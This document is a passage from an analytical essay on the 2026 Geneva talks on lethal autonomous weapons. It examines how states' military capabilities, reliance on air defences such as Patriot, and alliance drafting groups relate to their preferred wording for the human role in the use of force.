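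The Geneva text has a close counterpart to the American directive's idea of a "specific target group", but not to its exemption for defensive weapons. A test based on purpose or primary function might have exempted such weapons, since a close-in gun is plainly meant to defend a ship.

Türkiye secured some protection by declaring its understanding that the measures on human control do not rule out autonomous functions within parameters a person has already authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation". A ship's gun in automatic mode fits that description. However, other states have not agreed to this interpretation.

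### Does owning such weapons predict the choice of word?

All six states that preferred "control and human judgment" on 1 September own automated air defences of some kind, as do many of those that preferred "human judgement and control". Germany, Greece and Spain operate Patriot, and Canadian and New Zealand frigates carry Phalanx. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) cites an estimate by SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, that at least 89 countries' armed forces use air defence systems. The paper notes that these countries include Russia, China and Brazil. Those three differed on both the wording and the need for a treaty.

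Perhaps depending on automated defences influences a government's choice of words more than merely owning them. Israel has lived under rocket fire for years, and its comments are the best evidence that governments choose words to protect these systems. Its delegate objected to any hint of ongoing control and said that people might exercise judgment through a weapon's design, its operating parameters and the decision to activate it, which is a fair description of how a crew controls an automatic missile defence.

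Ukraine depends at least as heavily on Patriot and other air defences, but it took no position on the order of the nouns. Its delegate opposed removing the draft's explanation of control and supported requiring people to determine, from an attack's anticipated effects, that it would be lawful. If dependence on automated defences made governments wary of "control", Ukraine should have been among the most wary.

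A government worried only about existing defences could also have simply relied on the draft report, which already stated that human judgment and control does not necessarily mean constant direct human control. Norway reminded the group of this statement, and China, which wanted human control at the core of the paragraph, asked to keep it. The statement resolves the worry about a gun that must react in seconds, yet Israel and the United States still wanted to separate "human" from "control", so either they did not trust the statement or they had other reasons.

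The best-known proposals from supporters of "control" mostly leave room for missile defences, so governments have less reason to resist the word to protect those systems. When Human Rights Watch first called for a ban in 2012, it was uneasy about Phalanx and Iron Dome, which it described as steps towards autonomy, but its proposed ban covered fully autonomous weapons, which it said did not exist yet.

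The ICRC has not asked for a formal exemption. In its August comments it insisted that the definition must not be "weakened or reduced in scope", so it wants missile defences covered. But its delegate told the group in September that the measures in the draft reflect existing military practice, including the use of existing autonomous weapons. A close-in gun could meet the ICRC's conditions without much change, because the anti-ship missiles it targets are military by nature and it covers a small area for a short time. Weapons like Patriot are harder cases because they protect a wide area that friendly or civilian aircraft may cross.

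On this evidence, the wish to protect existing weapons explains the disputes over definitions better than it explains the choice between "control", "judgment" and "involvement". A weapon outside the definition is exempt from every rule in the text, whereas changing the noun alters one provision, which other provisions can tighten or relax. China, for example, defended existing weapons in the debate on paragraph 25 but asked for "human control" in the debate on paragraph 36.

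The timing is compatible with a protective motive. States argued over which noun to use for the human role three days before the chair recorded that a weapon's purpose does not affect whether it meets the definition. A delegation that could not be sure the text would exclude its air defences had reason to soften the rules in case they applied.

### The Patriot losses and the falling standard

Bode and Watts, two political scientists who support a treaty, are much less comfortable with existing air defences than the ICRC is. They catalogued automated and autonomous features in 28 systems and studied several failures, including the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 and the Patriot friendly-fire incidents of 2003.

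On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile, and the equipment that should have identified it as friendly did not respond. The soldiers believed the missile was heading for them and had about a minute to act. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18 that the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

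Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* holds that automation and its speed were probably enough to cause the Tornado's loss, but that other equipment might have prevented it. The battery's communications suite was still in transit, so its crew had a poorer picture of what was in the sky. The paper also cites figures from the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel. In the first 30 days of combat, Patriot batteries might have been expected to counter nine ballistic missile attacks, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. Software that mistook one sortie in a thousand for a missile would produce 41 false alarms, more than four for every real attack.

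Bode and Watts argue that human control over automated defences has become meaningless because the systems are too fast and complex for operators to deliberate, and because engineers have automated one task after another, leaving people fewer decisions to make. Operators who once directed an engagement now supervise it passively, a role Bode and Watts call "minimal but impossibly complex". After accidents, armed forces have changed some tactics but have not reconsidered whether to keep adding automation.

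Bode and Watts then connect this practice to the talks in Geneva. As more countries buy these weapons and use them in the same way, a small human role comes to seem normal, although no government has argued for it in public. Diplomats may then agree on "meaningful human control" when operators in practice already have less control than that. If so, insisting on the word "control" would protect civilians only if the text also specified what operators must be able to do. Bode and Watts propose that operators should understand how the system selects targets, know enough about the situation around them, and be able to question the machine's choice and abort the attack.

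There is better evidence of the accidents than of the falling standard. Bode and Watts chose their detailed cases because something had gone wrong, so the cases can't show how often operators catch an error in time. In two of them, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, people misidentified an airliner and decided to fire, so these cases provide little evidence about automatic mode. Governments may also accept a small human role against missiles, which have nobody aboard, without accepting it for attacks on people or vehicles.

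The ICRC also uses existing practice as a guide but draws a more hopeful lesson from it, partly because it looks at limits on targets, area and time. These limits may work well for a close-in gun even though the sailor watching it has very little to decide. They would have done less to protect the Tornado, because the battery was in the right place and its crew believed they were firing at a legitimate target.

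*Machine Failing* (2024) partly answers Bode and Watts by tracing the Patriot losses to an earlier disconnect between the Army's users and the contractors who wrote the software. It finds similar failures of procurement and design behind three other cases, including Flight 655. The article does not deny human error, and it agrees with Bode and Watts that the people at the controls were set up to fail. But if it is right, the Patriot crews most needed software that its developers had built and corrected with them, and a rule about the operator's role at the moment of firing would come too late.

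Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who led the US Army's efforts to make Patriot operators more vigilant after 2003, concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automatic one. This applies to countries that buy the weapons as well as those that make them. Suspicion fell on a Kuwaiti-operated Patriot after a more recent friendly-fire incident in Kuwait, but anonymous officials blamed a Kuwaiti fighter jet, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. The cause is still disputed, so the incident is not yet evidence against Patriot's automation.

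## Military capability and the split over a ban

Dozens of countries own automated air defences, but far fewer can develop a drone swarm that finds its own targets. This difference in capability roughly predicts which governments oppose a treaty, but it predicts their choice of noun much less well. The simple theory is that governments that expect to build such weapons avoid words that might bind them, while governments that can't build them demand "human control" because they give up nothing by doing so. China, the world's second-largest military spender, seems to contradict this theory.

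### What a capable state would give up

*Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a briefing paper from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs (Creutz, 2026), describes what developers hope to gain. Autonomous weapons could save soldiers' lives, free up manpower, process data faster than people can, keep working when the enemy jams communications and, arguably, hit targets more accurately.

Saving manpower matters most to armies that are running short of it. An army with 500 drone pilots can fly 500 ordinary attack drones at once, but it could fly 5,000 autonomous drones if each pilot could supervise ten. South Korea's armed forces shrank by about a fifth in six years, to roughly 450,000 in 2025, mainly because there were fewer young men to conscript.

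Strict rules would cancel these gains in different ways. If a person must be able to stop the drone until it strikes, the drone again needs a radio link, which the enemy can jam. If a person must weigh each attack, one supervisor can't handle ten drones in a busy battle. So a government worried about jamming has more reason to resist a strict duty of control, while one short of soldiers has more reason to resist a strict duty of judgment.

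Capable states also fear that rivals will cheat. Suppose a state takes as its baseline, worth zero, a world in which both it and its rival have the weapons. It would gain *b* if both gave them up and *a* if only it had them, and it would lose *d* if only the rival had them. If it thinks the rival will cheat with probability *p*, giving up the weapons pays only if

(1 − p) × (b − a) > p × d

If *b* − *a* is 1 and *d* is 4, the state should sign only if it thinks the chance that the rival will cheat is below 20 percent. If *a* is larger than *b*, it should not sign however much it trusts the rival. A state that can't build the weapons will be without them whether it signs or not, so it gives up nothing by signing, and the treaty might restrain the rival.

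It would be hard to convince anyone that the chance of cheating on a ban is low, because a software update could turn a drone that waits for approval into one that doesn't, and an inspector would see no difference in the airframe. *Controlling Tomorrow* (2019) gives another reason why states rarely restrict a technology before anyone has it. States keep their research secret to stop it from spreading, but secrecy also makes it hard to judge who is ahead. By the time the leading states notice others catching up, most technologies have already begun to emerge.

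The CCW has overcome this problem once, in 1995, when its members banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, although the United States and China had both been developing them. The model can account for that case, because blinding lasers would have decided few battles and *a* was probably small. But *a* seems less likely to be small for a weapon that multiplies the number of drones an army can fly.

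Capable states may also support rules. Peczeli (2024) observes that great powers have often used arms control to codify their advantages and stay ahead technologically. A government that already pays for extensive testing and legal review might welcome a treaty that required the same of everyone else. The American delegation's proposals in September tended to follow this pattern, since the measures it called always necessary, such as assessing an attack's expected effects, are ones a well-staffed military already takes.

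### American and Russian motives

Creutz attributes the American position largely to competition with China. Some experts think that China is developing autonomous weapons four or five times faster than the United States. Nobody outside the two programmes could measure that with confidence, but an official who believes it will see restraint as a serious disadvantage. In January 2026 the Trump administration adopted an "AI Acceleration Strategy" meant to secure American dominance in military AI. The following month the Pentagon ended its cooperation with the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to let it use the company's technology for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The dispute suggests that the administration does not want to leave such weapons to other countries.

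Russia's motives are less purely military. Russia emphasises the weapons' benefits, considers existing law sufficient and opposes "any artificial prohibitions" on developing or using them. But Creutz, drawing on research into Russia's identity as a great power, finds that its main concerns are an equal right to take part in the debate and a world with several centres of power. A state with those concerns would protect its veto in Geneva even if its drones were poor.

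### What the studies measured

The main statistical test is Rosendorf's *Predictors of support for a ban on killer robots* (2021). He argued that states favour banning a weapon in advance when they lack the capacity or incentive to develop it. He tested this at a time when about 30 states wanted a pre-emptive ban, using a cross-sectional dataset of national positions with one entry per country.

Countries with greater financial and technological capacities were less likely to support a ban. Democracies and autocracies were both less likely to support one than mixed regimes, which combine features of the two. States with a strong humanitarian orientation or long involvement in particular arms control regimes were more likely to support a ban. In the study's conclusion, Rosendorf warned that it would be "exceedingly difficult" to bring in Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States if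 campaigners kept insisting on a ban.

This is good evidence of a correlation, but data from one point in time can't show what would happen if a country became more capable. Rich states with advanced industries also tend to have powerful allies and dangerous rivals. Thirty supporters is a small number for estimating several effects at once. When Human Rights Watch reviewed positions in 2020, only 97 countries had explained their views, so a country missing from the list of supporters may never have considered the question.

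China was the only leading developer among those 30 countries, and it had asked for a ban on the use of fully autonomous weapons, not their development. Whether a dataset counts this as support for a ban has little effect on an average across all countries, but a large effect on any conclusion about the countries with the strongest militaries.

Justin Haner and Denise Garcia's *The Artificial Intelligence Arms Race* (2019) identified the United States, China, Russia, South Korea and the European Union as the leaders in developing autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots later listed the five most active countries as Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States, China and Israel. Neither list shows what causes a government's position, but every state on either list except China is among the twelve opponents of a treaty in the campaign's database.

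The European Union fits the theory badly. France, Germany and Italy were among the 39 states that declared themselves ready to negotiate in September 2025. The twelve opponents include Poland and Estonia, which has 1.4 million people and a small defence industry. Fear of Russia may explain the two countries' opposition better than their ability to build the weapons does. But Finland, which has the longest border with Russia of any EU country, was among the 39.

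*US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the campaign counted 130 countries in favour of a legally binding instrument and about a dozen against. Such an instrument is a milder demand than a ban, which the earlier count measured support for, so the increase from 30 to 130 is little evidence that governments changed their minds.

Votes at the UN General Assembly commit governments to even less. In December 2024, 166 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, and China, India, Israel and Iran were among those that abstained, according to Creutz. Stop Killer Robots reported a committee vote of 156 to 5 with 8 abstentions in November 2025, and Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, counted 163 votes in favour of another resolution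 in October 2026. Majorities of that size must include many states with advanced arms industries. At the review conference three weeks after the October vote, only around 100 states backed binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune.

### Treaty and noun compared

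None of these studies or votes measured which noun a government prefers. The table shows both outcomes for thirteen states, chosen because they are leading developers or are the hardest cases to explain. Military spending is SIPRI's estimate for 2024 in billions of dollars, and is only a rough measure of the ability to build autonomous weapons. The last column is based on the debate of 1 September 2026, in which the phrase "control and human judgment" suited governments that did not want to endorse "human control".

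| State | Spending | Binding treaty | Phrase preferred in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 997 | opposes | control and human judgment |
| China | 314 | in favour when "conditions are mature" | human judgment and control |
| Russia | 149 | opposes | either |
| Germany | 89 | ready to negotiate | human judgment and control |
| India | 86 | opposes | either |
| United Kingdom | 82 | opposes | control and human judgment |
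| France | 65 | ready to negotiate | no view on the order |
| Ukraine | 65 | unclear | no view on the order |
| South Korea | 48 | opposes | control and human judgment |
| Israel | 47 | opposes | control and human judgment |
| Italy | 38 | ready to negotiate | human judgment and control |
| Türkiye | 25 | opposes | no view on the order |
| Pakistan | 10 | ready to negotiate | human judgment and control |

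The 39 states that said they were "ready to negotiate" offered only to negotiate "an instrument", which may not mean a treaty. Creutz classes France, Germany and Italy with governments that could accept either a treaty or a non-binding text.

Military capability is a fairly good predictor of whether a state opposes a treaty, but a poor predictor of which wording it prefers. Seven of the thirteen states oppose a treaty, while only about a dozen states worldwide do. Four of the thirteen prefer "control and human judgment" and another four prefer "human judgment and control". The second group includes two of the four biggest spenders.

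A state's view of the proposed treaty is a better guide to the word it chooses for the human role, as it was among all the states that spoke in the September debate. This is partly because of what the treaty would contain. *Stepping back from the brink* (Sauer, 2021) describes regulation as codifying a legal obligation to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. If human control is the treaty's central duty, a government that opposes the treaty has a reason to keep that phrase out of preparatory texts.

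However, a government can oppose a treaty without objecting to its term for the human role. Russia and India oppose binding rules but could accept either phrase, apparently because they expect to block or weaken the obligation itself, so the wording concerns them less.

### China's "core element"

China's speech on 1 September shows how a capable state can support "control" and keep most of its freedom. According to the United Nations transcript, the delegate wanted human control to be a "core element" of the provision. The delegate also called human judgment very important, but regarded it as embedded in people's control over the weapon. As a compromise, the delegate supported a return to "human judgment and control".

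The delegate then went through the list of measures for exercising that control and asked to loosen every item on it:

- **Chain of command.** China considered the word "responsible" subjective, though it could be flexible about it. It also wanted to delete the detail that followed, apparently including the requirement that a human assess the legal obligations, because it saw these as internal affairs for which there could be no uniform standard.
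- **Limits on the operation.** China found limits on scale, duration and geographical scope "quite limiting" and would have kept only the types of targets.
- **Changes to the mission.** The rule that a weapon may not substantially change its own mission parameters without a human might, China feared, lead to constant human control.
- **Deactivation.** Instead of requiring that people be able to deactivate the weapon in time, China proposed that developers build in deactivation and self-destruction "as needed".

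If the group had accepted all of this, the officer at the air base would still have had to limit what the gun could shoot at. The list would not have required limits on how long the gun ran or how large an area it covered, although IHL might have.

China likewise accepts in principle the "two-tier" approach to a treaty, which would ban weapons that can't comply with IHL and regulate the others. But it wants states to agree first on a working definition and on the scope of regulation, and it has not said when conditions for a treaty will be mature. Creutz thinks China's rhetoric and votes let it appear a responsible great power while it invests heavily in autonomous warfare. In 2024 China displayed a robot dog armed with a machine gun, and in December 2025 the Jiutian, a large drone designed to release a swarm of smaller ones, made its first successful flight.

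China's use of the word "control" can't simply be dismissed as propaganda. China objected to making the measures mandatory on the grounds that different battlefields call for different ways of complying with the law, and Australia, Canada and Israel also resisted mandatory measures. China's position on the measures is similar to that of other militarily capable states, and it differs from several of them mainly in favouring the word "control".

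Military capability therefore seems to predict a state's resistance to specific obligations better than it predicts the word the state prefers for the human role. Bangladesh, Sri Lanka and Pakistan were among the states that wanted the measures to be firm obligations. Bangladesh's delegate complained that permissive wording risked "turning essential safeguards into options", and Sri Lanka's feared that armies would cite operational context to lower the threshold for control. The pattern has exceptions, since Belgium also wanted mandatory measures and Finland, which is not a leading developer, saw the list as examples.

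### Pakistan, Türkiye and Ukraine

Pakistan was the first country to call for a ban, in 2013, and it still wants a treaty. Løvold reported that in November 2026 its delegation told the review conference that the decision on negotiations "makes or breaks the credibility of this convention". Yet Pakistan has nuclear weapons and a large army, and in May 2025 it and India used large numbers of drones against each other. It could buy autonomous weapons, and probably build simple ones, so renouncing them would mean giving up a military option.

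Pakistan's position is easier to understand in comparison with India, which spends more than eight times as much on its armed forces and opposes a treaty. A government that expects its main rival to win an arms race can gain from a rule that binds both, even if it has to give up some weapons of its own. Pakistan's capability relative to India therefore probably matters more to its position than its absolute capability. That would also explain why Pakistan insists that the measures are not "a menu" from which states may choose, since optional limits would do little to restrain India.

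Türkiye makes the opposite choice with a much smaller budget than India's. It exports drones successfully, and one of them, the Kargu-2, may have hunted fighters in Libya in 2020, although it is unclear whether it acted autonomously. Before the expert group adopted its report in September, the Turkish delegate said the group's work should be neither a step towards a legally binding instrument nor the basis for one. According to the United Nations transcript, the delegate added that nothing in the report should affect legitimate research, development and industrial activities, or require states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data.

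Those are an arms manufacturer's concerns, and they are among the clearest signs in the record that industrial capability shapes a state's position on a treaty. They had no visible effect on Türkiye's choice of noun. It took no side on the word order and said it fully agreed with human control as policy. Türkiye is also not on the campaign's list of twelve opponents, so the list probably understates how many militarily capable states oppose a treaty.

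Ukraine's delegate gave the draft "overall endorsement", according to a United Nations (2026) transcript, and opposed removing whole paragraphs from it. The delegate also asked for stronger language on bias in a weapon's data and software, with "must" in place of "should", because precautions in attack are "a duty, not an option". Yet Ukraine should be the theory's best case, because it is short of soldiers, its enemy jams its radio links every day, and it uses drones that can finish an attack by themselves.

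The endorsement may restrict Ukraine less than it seems to. A drone that loses its signal after the operator has picked out a particular bomber would probably fall outside the draft's definition, and so outside its rules. Ukraine also asked for military necessity to be listed among the legal principles, and questioned whether one disputed paragraph was meant to be as absolute as the bans on weapons of mass destruction.

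A country under attack can also support legal rules for reasons that have little to do with its own weapons. Ukraine accuses Russia of violating IHL and wanted the text to affirm that states must suppress and investigate violations. It also depends on military aid from governments that favour negotiations, such as Germany. Its position is still evidence that needing autonomous weapons does not make a government hostile to rules on human control.

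### Regime type, disarmament records and campaigners

Rosendorf's finding about mixed regimes is hard to interpret. Elected leaders may want autonomous weapons because they fear casualties among their own troops, and autocrats may want them because machines don't mutiny, which would leave mixed regimes with weaker incentives than either. Among the thirteen states in the table, though, regime type explains very little. Russia, an autocracy, opposes a treaty, but so do the United States, India, South Korea and Britain, which are democracies. Germany, France and Italy, also democracies, are ready to negotiate.

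A country's disarmament record is a stronger rival explanation. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed treaty negotiations in October 2026, with 25 days of meetings in 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). None of them is a leading developer of autonomous weapons, which fits the capability theory. But all except Brazil, which has manufactured cluster munitions, have also joined the convention that bans them.

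The thirteen states in the table help a little to separate the two explanations. Britain, France, Germany and Italy joined the cluster munitions convention, and three of those four are ready to negotiate on autonomous weapons. Of the nine that stayed out, only Pakistan is ready to negotiate. Membership of the convention therefore matches readiness to negotiate more closely than military spending does. However, capability partly determines who joins such conventions, because a state that relies on cluster munitions has good reason to stay out. With so few cases, nobody can tell how much of the effect comes from humanitarian commitment.

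The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots has not achieved a ban, but its preferred phrase, "meaningful human control", has spread widely. *When stigmatization does not work* (Solovyeva and Hynek, 2023) attributes the campaign's failure to win a ban after ten years, despite its resources and support, to "over-securitization", meaning that it presented the weapons as too extreme a threat. Belgium's delegate recalled in September that many delegations, including its own, had started from "meaningful human control", and that "human judgment and control" was already a compromise. Norway called that compromise "a major concession". Both countries are NATO members with modern armed forces, so the phrase also appealed to states with military capabilities it could restrict.

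Britain and France are closely matched military powers. Both have nuclear weapons, permanent seats on the UN Security Council and large arms industries, and both have given up landmines and cluster munitions. Yet France was ready to negotiate in 2025 and did not object to the order of the nouns used for the human role, while Britain opposes a treaty and prefers the phrase that separates "human" from "control".

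## How allies align their wording

Britain works more closely with the American armed forces than France does, which may help explain why Britain and France chose different words. In *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Gerald Mako finds that the British position closely mirrors the American one and attributes this partly to interoperability, the ability of two armed forces to operate together. If he is right, other states that fight, buy weapons and draft papers with the United States should also tend to use its vocabulary.

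### What allies gain from a common term

Suppose the air base hosts squadrons from several countries, and at noon an American officer hands the anti-drone gun over to a German one. If American rules let the officer rely on the gun's settings, but German rules require someone who can stop the gun to stay at the screen, how the gun may be used changes with the shift. The coalition's legal advisers would have to write that difference into the orders. Such national restrictions, which soldiers call caveats, complicated NATO's command in Afghanistan for years.

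The advisers would not need to do this work if both governments adopted the same rule, but agreeing on a term might not be enough. Both could sign a text requiring "human judgment" and still disagree about whether the officer may leave the screen.

Allies have also fought together despite much bigger legal differences. The convention banning cluster munitions lets its members join operations with non-members that might use them, but a member may not expressly ask for the weapons when it alone decides which munitions are used. Several American allies, including Britain, pressed for that clause because they expected to keep fighting alongside the United States. Joint operations give governments a reason to coordinate their wording, but governments can also keep their differences and agree on an exception that lets them operate together.

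Shared equipment creates a more practical need for common wording, because engineers building one aircraft for three air forces want one description of what its operators must be able to do. Funders can impose such a description. The European Defence Fund, which pays for joint research and development, makes meaningful human control a condition of funding, as Mako notes. The fund's regulation excludes only lethal autonomous weapons that leave no possibility of meaningful human control over selecting and engaging targets in strikes against people, and it still allows money for defensive countermeasures. An Estonian company might therefore have to show "meaningful human control" to win a European grant and "appropriate levels of human judgment" to sell the same drone to the Pentagon.

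European programmes also rely heavily on American cloud services, components and software for combining sensor data. Mako doubts that European governments can fully enforce their own standard in weapons that contain so much American technology. When a country buys a finished American weapon, the Pentagon has already assessed it against the US directive, regardless of which term the buyer's diplomats use in Geneva.

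Allies gain influence in the talks by writing papers together. A paper with eleven sponsors is harder for a chair to ignore than a speech by one delegate, and joint papers let small delegations support detailed proposals they lacked the staff to draft.

### How American phrases reached NATO

Mako and Al-Thani argue in a Lieber Institute post that American positions shape allied doctrine and rules of engagement, but they give no example of a doctrine that changed for this reason. The wording of NATO's principles is better evidence. In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for artificial intelligence. Under the first, personnel are to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care". NATO's first AI strategy, published in October 2021, has six "principles of responsible use". The principle on responsibility and accountability contains the Pentagon's exact phrase, then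 adds that "clear human responsibility shall apply".

Another Pentagon passage was adopted more widely. The Pentagon wanted AI systems to be able to "detect and avoid unintended consequences", and people to be able to disengage or deactivate any system that did not behave as intended. NATO's governability principle repeats both ideas in nearly the same words and adds "appropriate human-machine interaction". The safeguards in the American-led *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* of November 2023 also include both ideas.

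NATO decides by consensus, so Norway and Germany accepted "judgment and care" in its AI principles along with every other member. The revised strategy of July 2024 kept the principles, and by then Finland and Sweden had joined. But the principles cover all military uses of AI, including software that schedules aircraft repairs. A government could easily accept "judgment and care" for that purpose and still want "control" over weapons that choose their own targets. In March 2026, the American delegation in Geneva proposed "good faith human judgement and care". Its allies had already accepted part of that phrase in Brussels, but the proposal did not settle the disagreement over wording.

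### What the shared texts call the human role

Besides NATO's principles, allies have backed several texts since 2023. In March 2023 Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* to the expert group. Poland and others joined later. The Political Declaration, which any state could endorse, followed in November. In 2025 eleven European states submitted a working paper on the "human element", listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. That November the European Union (2025) set out a common position for the treaty's annual meeting. In February 2026 the REAIM summit on responsible AI in the military domain, held in A Coruña, Spain, produced *Pathways to Action* (REAIM, 2026).

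| Text | Words for the human role | Backers |
|---|---|---|
| NATO principles, 2021, kept in 2024 | "appropriate levels of judgment and care"; "clear human responsibility" | all NATO members |
| Draft articles, March 2023 | "responsibility of the commanders and operators" | 6 states, later 11 |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | "appropriate care"; "context-informed judgments" | nearly 60 states by late 2024 |
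| European working paper, 2025 | "human element" (title) | 11 states |
| EU statement, November 2025 | "context-appropriate human judgment and control" | the EU |
| REAIM summit text, 2026 | "human judgement"; "human involvement" | 45 states |

Only the EU statement explicitly calls for human control of the weapon. The draft articles don't require "judgment" or "involvement" either, even though the governments that prefer those words helped write the articles. The phrase "human judgement" appears only in an annex that reprints the expert group's earlier conclusions.

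Instead, the draft articles describe what people must do and who answers for it. States may not design a weapon to carry out attacks for which the commanders and operators using it would not be responsible. They may develop a weapon only if people can anticipate and control its effects, as the principles of distinction and proportionality require. A soldier may rely on the weapon to choose targets only in good faith and with due diligence. Whether that reliance is lawful may depend on how well the weapon is expected to choose targets, what alternatives exist and how urgent the situation is. A crew under missile attack could therefore rely on an automatic gun more readily than a staff planning a raid for the following week.

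Much of what the six governments' articles describe is human control, although they use no noun for the human role. They list ways to "control, limit, or otherwise affect" the types of targets, the duration and the area of an operation, and they mention monitoring the weapon as a possible precaution. But the last article says that the text creates no new legal obligation. The governments may have left out a noun because they could not agree on one, or because they didn't need one, since they organised the text around the existing rules on attacks and treated the human role as part of each rule.

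The first version of the Political Declaration, in February 2023, called for personnel to exercise appropriate care, "including appropriate levels of human judgment", which is the Pentagon's own formula. The November version calls only for "appropriate care", and it also drops a sentence about human control over nuclear weapons. It does call for training that enables personnel to make "context-informed judgments", but that is a goal of the training and much weaker than a standard for using force. The United States was leading work on the text and defending "judgment" in Geneva at the time, but it gave up its preferred phrase, presumably to attract more endorsements. The concession carried little risk because the Declaration is not binding.

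States that endorsed the Declaration promised to put its measures into practice, publish information about doing so and recruit other states. Its current standing is uncertain. Mako still treated French and German endorsement as part of those countries' policy in May 2026, but it is unclear how actively the current American administration promotes the text.

Both the Declaration and the draft articles contain the word "control" in one fixed phrase. They call for a responsible human chain of "command and control", which the expert group had already endorsed in its guiding principles. Here "control" means authority over subordinates, so a government can agree to the phrase without accepting a duty to control a machine. Spain's ambassador objected to the phrase in September 2026, according to the United Nations transcript. The ambassador said that an army has one chain of command, which already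 includes responsibility for control, and wanted the text to say only "chain of command".

The wording of the REAIM summit texts has changed over time. The 2024 text from Seoul, which the United States endorsed, used all three nouns, calling for appropriate human involvement, including measures related to human judgment and control over the use of force. Spain's Foreign Ministry, which hosted the next summit, still summarised the first two summits as supporting "Appropriate human judgment and control". In the 2026 text, "human judgement" appears in a sentence on software that advises commanders, which says the software should support that judgement and not replace it. The next sentence says that the degree of "human involvement" should be appropriate to the context, the function, the risks and human factors such as fatigue, which is close to the British formula of 2022. "Control" appears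 only in "chains of command and control" and in a warning about losing it.

### Two drafting groups

Allies split into two groups in Geneva. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* shows that the draft articles had ten sponsors by 2024, after Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania joined the original six. Czechia became the eleventh in 2025. The European paper of that year came from Bulgaria, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden, none of which sponsored the draft articles.

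The groups also divided over the joint statement that Brazil read out in September 2025, which described "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as a key principle and called for negotiations. Ten of the eleven European sponsors joined it. The Netherlands, whose ambassador was chairing the expert group, did not, perhaps to appear neutral. None of the eleven sponsors of the draft articles joined. Two months later Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted a paper on behalf of 44 states, now including Hungary but again no sponsor of the draft articles.

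NATO members are also split. Seventeen of the 32 were among those 44 states, eight sponsored the draft articles, and seven were in neither group. Any pressure from alliance membership to use the same phrase was too weak to keep these governments together.

The debate of 1 September 2026 on whether to put "control" first is a more direct test. The table sorts the members of both groups by the preference they stated that day.

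| Preference | Sponsors of the draft articles | Sponsors of the European paper |
|---|---|---|
| "control and human judgment" | Australia, Japan, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | none |
| "human judgment and control", open to the other | Canada | Bulgaria, Germany, Italy, Norway, Spain |
| Accepts either | none | Denmark, Sweden |
| No position on the order | Czechia | Finland, France |
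| Did not speak on these paragraphs | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland | Luxembourg, Netherlands |

Six states at the meeting preferred the newer phrase. Five of them had sponsored the draft articles, and the sixth was Israel. No sponsor of the European paper preferred it, and Norway said it was "very skeptical" of the change. A state's drafting group therefore predicts its choice of phrase much better than NATO membership does.

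That doesn't mean the groups caused the choice. The 2023 version of the draft articles requires neither phrase, so its sponsors can't have picked up the newer one from the text. They may have come together because they already shared a view of the law, or because none of them wanted a treaty. Years of drafting together could then have made their wording more alike, but that effect would be hard to separate from their initial agreement.

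Canada sponsored the draft articles from the beginning, belongs to NATO and runs a joint air defence command with the United States, so it had about as much reason as Britain to match the American wording. But according to the United Nations transcript, its delegate preferred to keep "human judgment and control" and would accept the newer phrase only if the text still described how people determine what control is needed.

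Partners in joint fighter programmes sometimes prefer the same wording, but not always. France, Germany and Spain, the partners in the Future Combat Air System, all sponsored the European paper. Britain, Italy and Japan are developing another fighter, also meant to fly with uncrewed aircraft, but Italy did not share the British and Japanese preference in September. The three will presumably have to agree on what the pilot can order an uncrewed aircraft to do, but they evidently did not need to agree on a term for the human role first.

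### A phrase that crossed between the groups

"Measures of control" gained wider support than any of the full formulas. Britain proposed the idea in March 2026, and in September the French delegate called it promising. Japan supported the British proposal to link human judgment with such measures. Australia used the phrase, and the American delegation wrote it into its redraft of the paragraph on context. The phrase thus appealed both to governments that had sponsored the draft articles and to France, which had sponsored the European paper.

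The phrase was clearly appealing because engineers or planners can take some of the measures it covers weeks before an attack. This fit France's existing view that control could be indirect and take place throughout a weapon's life cycle. The phrase also let the United States avoid the term "human control".

The groups also overlapped on specific limits. Germany, Italy, Spain and Denmark accepted deleting the limit on how many attacks a weapon may make by itself, as did South Korea and Czechia from the other group. Czechia's delegate argued that a defence against many incoming threats may have to make many attacks in a short time, so the number alone is a poor guide to whether its use is lawful. Norway wanted the limit restored, which put Germany closer to South Korea than to Norway on this point, although Germany and Norway had sponsored the same paper and preferred the same phrase for the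 human role.

### Do states hold one position or sign what is on offer?

Germany has endorsed at least six of these texts, counting those of NATO and the EU. Their terms for the human role are "judgment and care", "appropriate care", "judgment and control" and "involvement". Germany's own explanation is fairly consistent, although the varied wording could suggest indifference. In September its delegate preferred the older order of the nouns but considered the content of the whole passage more important. Mako reports that Germany has promoted the two-tier approach since 2021, and none of the six texts prevents it from continuing to do so.

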